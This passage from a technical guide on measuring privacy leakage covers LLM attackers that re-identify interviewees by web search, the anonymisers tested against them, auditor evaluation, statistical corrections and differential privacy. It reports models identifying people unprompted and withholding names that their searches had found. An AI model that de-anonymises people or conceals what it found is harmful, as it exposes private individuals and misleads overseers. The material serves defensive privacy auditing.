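The attackers' confidence ratings also helped identify which of their answers were correct. For six of the strongest attackers, only 18–45% of all the names they suggested were correct, compared with 89–97% of those they marked as high confidence. Under the EDPB's and ICO's approach to certainty, this makes the attack much more serious than it would appear from its overall error rate.

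The team then tested ways to protect 143 interviews in which at least one attacker had already identified the person. The table shows how often, on average, twelve attacker configurations identified that person.

| Protection | People identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75% |
| Presidio | 62% |
| Presidio, then rewording | 46% |
| Redaction by a small model trained on earlier attacks | 35% |
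| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34% |

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters because the researchers had already redacted the direct identifiers. At least one attacker still identified 85% of the people. That figure applies only to interviews that were already vulnerable, and the people in them are all unusually visible online.

Li and colleagues designed an anonymiser called AURA to defend against this kind of attack. A model with web search first reads each interview and lists the kinds of detail that could identify that interviewee. Other models then rewrite only the passages that contain those details. The team tested AURA on its 53 vulnerable interviews.

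| Anonymiser | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 96% |
| Iterative anonymiser | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66% |
| AURA (one of the Qwen versions) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76% |

AURA protected fewer people when it used only a fixed list of eight types of detail. With GPT-4.1, the fixed list alone left 8, 14 and 10 people identifiable to the three attackers, compared with 4, 6 and 0 when AURA also chose details for each interview. As in RAT-Bench, much of the protection depended on knowing which details to look for. This is also difficult for an auditor without web search, because it can't check which details in a text also appear online.

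### Weak attackers and refusals

How risky a text looks depends on the attacker used to test it. After Presidio had cleaned the 143 AgentDoxx interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 27% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, also with web search and at its highest reasoning setting, identified 79%. An evaluator who used only the older model would have underestimated the leakage by about two-thirds.

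The best attacker also varies with the task. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, asked models to find a person's film ratings among 1,000 anonymous records. Given only two of the ratings, with some errors added, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 only 53%. With so little information, Claude often did not settle on one of several candidates. Given four ratings, both models succeeded about 95% of the time or more.

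A model used as the attacker may refuse to guess personal details that it could infer. Krčo and colleagues tried models newer than GPT-4.1 and found that GPT-5 often refused. If an evaluator counts refusals as failed attacks, text that still reveals personal details can look private, even though a real adversary can switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

A model that refuses to identify people in one setting may still identify them in another. In 20 constructed cases, Ko and colleagues gave models an anonymous source and a named source with overlapping clues, along with an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 cases without being asked to identify anyone.

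Models may also find a name without reporting it. When Wen and Li instructed the attackers not to identify people, the average success rate fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of cases where a model withheld the name, the name had appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, yet its searches had returned the right name for 62% of the interviews. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would have recorded a success rate of 0% for it.

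How an evaluator counts refusals can decide the result. Suppose an attacker answers for 60 of 100 texts, gets 30 right and refuses the other 40. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. If it would have been right about all 40 refused texts, the rate would be 70%. Duong and colleagues found that the way they counted refusals determined whether one of their editing tools was clearly more private than another. Evaluators should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

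Using several attackers reduces the risk of relying on a weak one. Counting a text as leaking if any attacker succeeds gives a cautious result, such as the 85% for AgentDoxx after Presidio. However, only someone with the answer key knows which attacker was right. A real adversary given five different names by five models would have to choose one, and might choose the wrong person.

The choice of attacker seems to affect measured leakage rates more than it affects the ranking of tools. Duong and colleagues made 504 comparisons between cleaned texts, and changing the attacker altered the result of 124. In 119 of these, a clear difference became unclear or an unclear one became clear, and only five switched direction. Oh and colleagues also found nearly the same ranking of anonymisers with three different attackers. An operator can therefore be more confident in the ranking of tools than in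 the leakage rate measured for each one.

### Correct guesses that don't come from the text

An attacker can also guess correctly without learning anything from the text. If half the people in a dataset are women, an attacker who always guesses "woman" will be right half the time. The attacker baseline is how often the attacker guesses correctly without seeing the audited text.

Duong and colleagues subtract this baseline using the formula QuasiLeak-Bench applies to its clues, but they replace chance with the attacker's confidence without the text. If the attacker's confidence in the true answer rises from 50% without the text to 80% with it, the leakage is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A similar calculation works for success rates. The strongest attack on Clio succeeded for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guesses made without the summaries, so the leakage is 0.17/0.78, or about 0.22.

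RAT-Bench doesn't subtract a baseline, but its use of population statistics partly makes up for this. A lucky guess that someone was born in the US adds almost nothing to the risk, because most of the population was born there. Lucky guesses matter more in SPIA, where every correct fact counts equally.

The baseline should include general knowledge that an adversary could reasonably have. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), which studies tables of records, argues that a baseline is too low if it ignores outside statistics. In the earlier example of a district with 500 teachers, 375 were women. An adversary who already knows that someone teaches there can guess "woman" and be right 75% of the time. If the text raises the adversary's accuracy to 80%, the leakage is 0.2. A 50% baseline would give 0.6, because it would count what the adversary could have guessed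 without the text as leakage.

A low leakage score can also come from misleading the attacker. Duong and colleagues set the score to zero whenever the attacker's confidence falls below the baseline. To test the effect, they built an editor that swapped gendered words, such as "he" for "she". It misled the attacker on 74% of the people in the medical questions, and so received the best privacy score of any editor on those texts. But the information was still in the text. When the team told the attacker about the swap, its average confidence in the correct answer rose from 25% to 77%.

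Replacing details with false ones has a similar weakness. In AgentDoxx, several attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and identified the person anyway. False details can also lead an attacker to an unrelated person. An evaluator can detect misleading edits by counting the people for whom the attacker's confidence falls well below the baseline, instead of recording zero leakage for all of them.

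## Building an audit and estimating the leakage it misses

A team that wants to know how much its auditor misses needs both test texts and a random sample of real output. The test texts show which clues the auditor catches. They can't show how many leaks get past it, because nobody knows in advance how often each kind of clue occurs in real output. The sample does show this, but it usually contains too few leaks of any one kind to show where the auditor fails.

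Building the audit and estimating the leakage it misses both require labels, so the team starts from its threat model. Suppose the texts are summaries of calls to the health service of a town with 5,000 residents. The adversary is a stranger who knows the town, and a text leaks if fewer than five residents fit its description.

### Writing matched pairs

A matched pair is two texts that differ only in one indirect identifier or one combination of them. The auditor should flag one text and pass the other. If it does so consistently, that difference must be the reason.

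The running passage can be the leaking half of several pairs. About 1 or 2 people in the town fit it.

| What changes | Harmless version | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Age | "She is in her forties, teaches at the village school, and has had night sweats since March." | 8 to 20 |
| Job | "She is 47 and has had night sweats since March." | About 30 |
| Combination | "One caller is 47, another teaches at the village school, and a third has had night sweats since March." | 65 for the first caller, 125 for the second |

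The combination pair is the most informative because both versions contain the same age, job and symptom. To get this pair right, the auditor has to detect that in one version all the details belong to the same person.

The labels should not depend on how the team estimates the number of people. The estimates with and without the independence assumption fell on opposite sides of five in the earlier district of 20,000, but both are well below five in a town of 5,000.

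Pronouns need different scoring because changing "she" to "they" at most doubles the number of people who fit the description, so both versions of this passage would still be leaks. The team can instead check whether the auditor lists the pronoun among its findings or changes its rating when the pronoun changes.

Pairs also reveal an auditor that reacts to the subject of a text and not to the clue. Suppose a team tests 60 pairs:

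| Auditor's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged both versions | 21 |
| Flagged only the leak | 9 |
| Flagged only the harmless version | 3 |
| Flagged neither | 27 |

The auditor's sensitivity is 50% (30 of 60), but it also flagged 40% of the harmless versions (24 of 60), so the sensitivity alone makes it look better than it is. Only the 12 pairs with different verdicts show whether the clue made a difference. They split 9 to 3, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time if the clue made no difference, so this is weak evidence that the auditor responds to the clue at all.

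The easiest way to write realistic pairs is to edit real summaries that reviewers have judged harmless. The pairs should involve different people and situations, because 60 rewordings of one passage provide much less evidence than 60 separate cases.

### Harmless texts with similar detail

The harmless texts should contain about as much personal detail as the leaks. If they were all recipes and travel plans, an auditor that flagged every mention of an age would have a false positive rate near zero in the test but a very high one on real medical summaries. Matched pairs provide suitable harmless texts automatically, and the team can add harmless summaries from its real output.

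False positives matter more as leaks become rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often people see banned content. They calculate that when 0.1% of items break a rule and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the positive findings are wrong. A team that tested its auditor on 100 harmless texts couldn't tell a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 2%.

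### How many texts each category needs

The team should report sensitivity separately for each category of clue. Suppose an auditor catches 58 of 60 leaks that depend on an exact age, 40 of 60 that depend on a job, and 3 of 60 that depend on a sequence of events. Its overall sensitivity is 56%, but its sensitivities for the three categories are 97%, 67% and 5%.

If the auditor misses none of *n* independent leaks in a category, then by the rule of three its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The same calculation was used for the 163 medical summaries, but with catches in place of misses.

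| Upper limit on the miss rate | Leaks needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so 60 leaks with one miss give a limit of 8% instead of 5%.

The same rule applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. If an auditor misses none of the 540 leaks in a test, the upper limit on its overall miss rate is about 0.6%. If the leaks fall evenly into nine categories, the limit for each category rises to 5%. The guide also stresses that a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in its trial.

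For indirect identifiers, the team will usually see misses and should report the miss rate with an ordinary confidence interval. For example, 12 misses in 60 leaks is a miss rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%.

### Testing the whole system with separate models

The auditor, the attacker and the model that writes the test texts should come from different model families. Models tend to do better on tests written by their own family, so using the same family to write and audit the texts could inflate the measured sensitivity. If the attacker is the same model as the auditor, it may miss the same clues, and the team would then record a leak as safe text.

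The test should also run through the complete system, including the rule that turns a finding into a flag. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a language model that checked conversations with a coffee brand's ordering assistant, which their company runs. In 220 conversations, the model wrote a note about a suspected bug 125 times, but the system reported no failures. Its pass-or-fail result depended only on technical failures and a few fixed checks, not on the model's scores.

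The scoring form also had only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The model scored 113 of 114 notes about mishandled orders under "brand voice" because no heading fitted them. A privacy auditor could fail similarly if it noted in its justification that an age and a job were revealing together, but its scale had no level for that. The team should therefore save the justifications and compare them with the ratings. If the justifications mention clues that the ratings missed, a better scale or flagging rule may fix the problem without a better model.

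### Sampling the texts that passed

Suppose the health service produces 1,000 summaries. Twenty leak through a direct identifier and 80 through a combination of indirect ones, though the team doesn't know this. The auditor catches 96% of the direct leaks and 2% of the indirect ones, which are roughly the rates for Clio's auditor prompt on inserted details and on the 163 medical summaries, respectively. It also flags 1% of the harmless summaries.

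| Kind of text | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct leaks | 20 | 96% | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| Indirect leaks | 80 | 2% | 1.6 | 78.4 |
| Harmless | 900 | 1% | 9.0 | 891.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 29.8 | 970.2 |

If the team reviews only the 30 flagged texts, it will find about 21 real leaks and may conclude that the auditor works well. The other 79 leaks are among the 970 texts that passed, so the team has to draw a random sample from those too.

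Each sampled text should go to both an attacker, which can combine clues that people overlook, and human reviewers, who can spot the attacker's mistakes and may know local facts that it lacks. The reviewers should not see the auditor's verdict, which could influence them. A team that holds the original records can check the attacker's guesses against them. It should run the attack only on systems approved to handle those records, since a model that searches the web may send parts of a text elsewhere.

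The team also needs a baseline that measures how often an attacker guesses correctly about the same people without seeing the text. The cautious version of the attack on Clio gave answers for 17 targets and was right about all of them, while a model guessing without Clio's summaries was right about only 4 of those 17.

The baseline also depends on how well prepared the guesser is. Annamalai and colleagues raised their baseline from 22% to 36% by adding an example of each disease to the guesser's prompt. A team that uses a poorly prepared guesser will count some facts as leaked by the text when an adversary could have guessed them without it.

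Careful reviewers still miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations without seeing the model's scores. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 flagged by both. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

A team can estimate how much its own review misses by secretly adding known leaks to the sample. Suppose it reviews 200 of the 970 passed summaries, and the reviewers and attacker together confirm 10 real leaks and find 24 of 40 planted ones, or 60%. Dividing 10 by 0.6 gives an estimate of about 17 real leaks, or 8.3% of the sample. The same percentage of all 970 passed summaries is about 81, while the true number is 79. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 5% to 15% of the passed summaries, so the estimate is less precise than this match suggests. It also assumes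 that the planted leaks are about as hard to find as the real ones.

The same adjustment applies to the rule of three. If a team finds no leaks in 300 passed texts, at most about 1% of passed texts leak, provided the team's review catches every leak. If the review catches only half of them, the limit rises to about 2%.

### Finding rare leaks with a weighted sample

When leaks are very rare, a simple random sample may contain none. Dobi and colleagues address this by sampling risky items more often. At Pinterest, each item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and a risk score from another model, but even items with a low score have some chance. The final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

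The health service could do this by separating summaries about one person from summaries about general questions. Suppose 170 of the passed summaries are about one person and 800 are not. The team reviews 100 from each group and finds 40 leaks in the first and 1 in the second. The estimate is 170 × 40% + 800 × 1%, or 76 missed leaks. Pooling the two samples would give 41 leaks in 200 texts and wrongly suggest that about a fifth of all passed summaries leak.

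The team needs to sample the 800 general summaries even though they seem safe. If it skipped them, it would never discover a kind of leak that its risk score fails to detect.

### Correcting the flag rate

Reviewing texts by hand is expensive, so researchers often estimate the true rate from the automated flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses specificity, the share of harmless texts that the auditor passes (1 minus the false positive rate).

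An auditor's flags consist of real leaks that it catches and harmless texts that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Several recent papers apply this to language models used as judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that rated 1,000 answers, and used 200 labelled examples to estimate its error rates. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

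The correction may be small when the classifier is good. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) measured how many add-on "skills" for AI agents contain security vulnerabilities. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them and had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The corrected rate was 26.5%, because the missed vulnerabilities and the false alarms nearly cancelled out.

### How the correction can make the estimate worse

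In the health service example, the flag rate is 2.98% and the specificity is 99%. Suppose the team measured its auditor's sensitivity only on texts with direct identifiers, and got 96%:

(0.0298 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0198 / 0.95 = 2.1%

The true rate is 10%, so the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the raw flag rate of 3%. If the team had measured the auditor's error rates on 100 leaks and 300 harmless texts, the 95% interval would run from near 0% to about 4%, and the team would be confident in an estimate that is far too low.

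The formula is fine, but the sensitivity is wrong for this output. Lee and colleagues state that the formula assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled examples as on the real data. That assumption allows the share of leaks to differ between the two, but here the kind of leak differs. The labelled leaks were all direct, while 80% of the real ones are indirect, so the auditor's true sensitivity is 20.8%. With that sensitivity, the formula gives the correct answer of 10%.

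*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on the same assumption. It used the correction to estimate how often different peer reviewers raised similar points. The labelled examples came from comparisons involving AI reviewers, but the paper also applied the error rates to pairs of human reviewers. It calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

Measuring sensitivity by category doesn't fully solve the problem, because the team still has to know what share of the leaks falls into each category. If it guessed that half were indirect, it would use a sensitivity of 49% and estimate a leak rate of 4.1%. To find the real shares, it needs a random sample of the output, and that sample already gives an estimate of the leak rate.

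### When the auditor is too weak to correct

The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect auditor and 0 for one that flags leaks and harmless texts equally often. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction becomes unstable as J gets small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator.

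In the example, J is 0.95 for direct identifiers but only 0.01 for indirect ones, since the auditor flags 2% of those leaks and 1% of the harmless texts. If the batch contained only the indirect leaks and the harmless texts, the true rate would be 8.2%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate would push the estimate below zero in one direction or up to 17% in the other.

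An auditor that flags nothing is even worse, because no correction can recover the true rate from its results. In another test of the ordering assistant, Zhang and colleagues found that the automated check flagged none of 100 conversations, while human review confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the formula can only give zero or a negative number.

J can also change with the texts the auditor reads. Fiedler had one judge mark biology answers from two models, and the judge's J was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. When he used the same error rates for both models on these answers, the corrected comparison ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. An operator who switches to a new summarizer should therefore measure the auditor's error rates again before deciding whether the new summaries leak less.

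Even a team that knew the right mix of leaks might do better without the correction. With 100 labelled leaks in the right proportions and 300 harmless texts, a corrected estimate of 10% has a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 18%. If accurate reviewers instead labelled 400 summaries drawn at random from a large output, the interval would be about 7% to 13%. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat using the same number of human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

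Another method starts from the human labels and uses the automated flags only to make the estimate more precise:

true rate = leak rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in all texts − flag rate in the sample)

The number λ is close to 1 for a very good auditor and close to 0 for a useless one. When λ is 0, the estimate is the human count. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared this method, PPI++, with the Rogan-Gladen correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and found PPI++ more precise. In Fiedler's simulations, the PPI++ intervals stayed reliable even when the judge was poor.

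Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type become biased if leaks are more or less common in the labelled texts than in the real output. This is a serious problem for a team that reuses an old set of labelled examples. A team can avoid it by labelling a fresh random sample of the output it wants to measure, which is safer for a privacy audit because the sample also reflects the real mix of direct and indirect leaks.

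### When no auditor is enough

Sampling can show that leaks are rare but not that there are none. Suppose an operator plans to publish a million summaries, and a perfect review of 3,000 random ones finds no leaks. By the rule of three, the whole set could still contain about 1,000 leaks. If even one leak would be unacceptable, the operator needs a different kind of protection.

The same is true if an adversary may know facts the operator can't anticipate, can combine many releases, or can plant text in the system. The auditor's assumptions about the reader may then be wrong in ways no test would reveal.

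Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, whatever the adversary knows. A process has this property if, for any set of possible outputs:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without the record + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. When ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including someone's conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. When ε is 25, the limit is 72 billion times, which guarantees almost nothing in the worst case.

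Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, apply this to summaries of chatbot conversations. Their system, developed at Google, works in four steps:

1. It groups similar conversations with a clustering method that adds random noise to the centre of each group.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that seem too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system counts the keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts.
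4. A language model writes a summary of each group from its top keywords alone.

The model that writes the summary never reads the conversations, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model following a privacy instruction. At the strongest setting tested, the noise typically changes each keyword count by about 5, which is enough to hide a disease that one person mentioned but not a topic that 60 people mentioned.

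Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a simplified version of Urania. Depending on the model family, the attack answered correctly 15% to 51% of the time with ε at 25, and 58% to 100% of the time with ε at 50, compared with 100% against Clio. They note that ε values this large would probably be inadequate in practice. Urania's developers tested it at stronger settings, with ε totalling about 5 to 17 across all its steps. The attack results therefore show that even a weak guarantee can help, but not how well Urania would resist the attack at those settings.

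The protection makes the summaries less useful. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by an ordinary, Clio-like system also appeared in Urania's summaries. The score was 0.91 without noise, 0.72 at the weakest privacy setting and 0.08 at the strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between those two settings. Language models comparing the summaries preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time, but they rated both systems below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so the preference is weak evidence of quality. Rare topics are probably the first to disappear, which is a serious loss for a team looking for unusual kinds of misuse.

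The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so someone who discusses an illness in ten conversations has much weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. Liu and colleagues leave protection across all of a user's conversations as an open problem.

Differential privacy doesn't work for a summary of a single patient's record, because the summary has to depend heavily on that patient and the guarantee forbids this. If an auditor is not reliable enough for these summaries, the operator has to restrict who can read them or leave out more detail.
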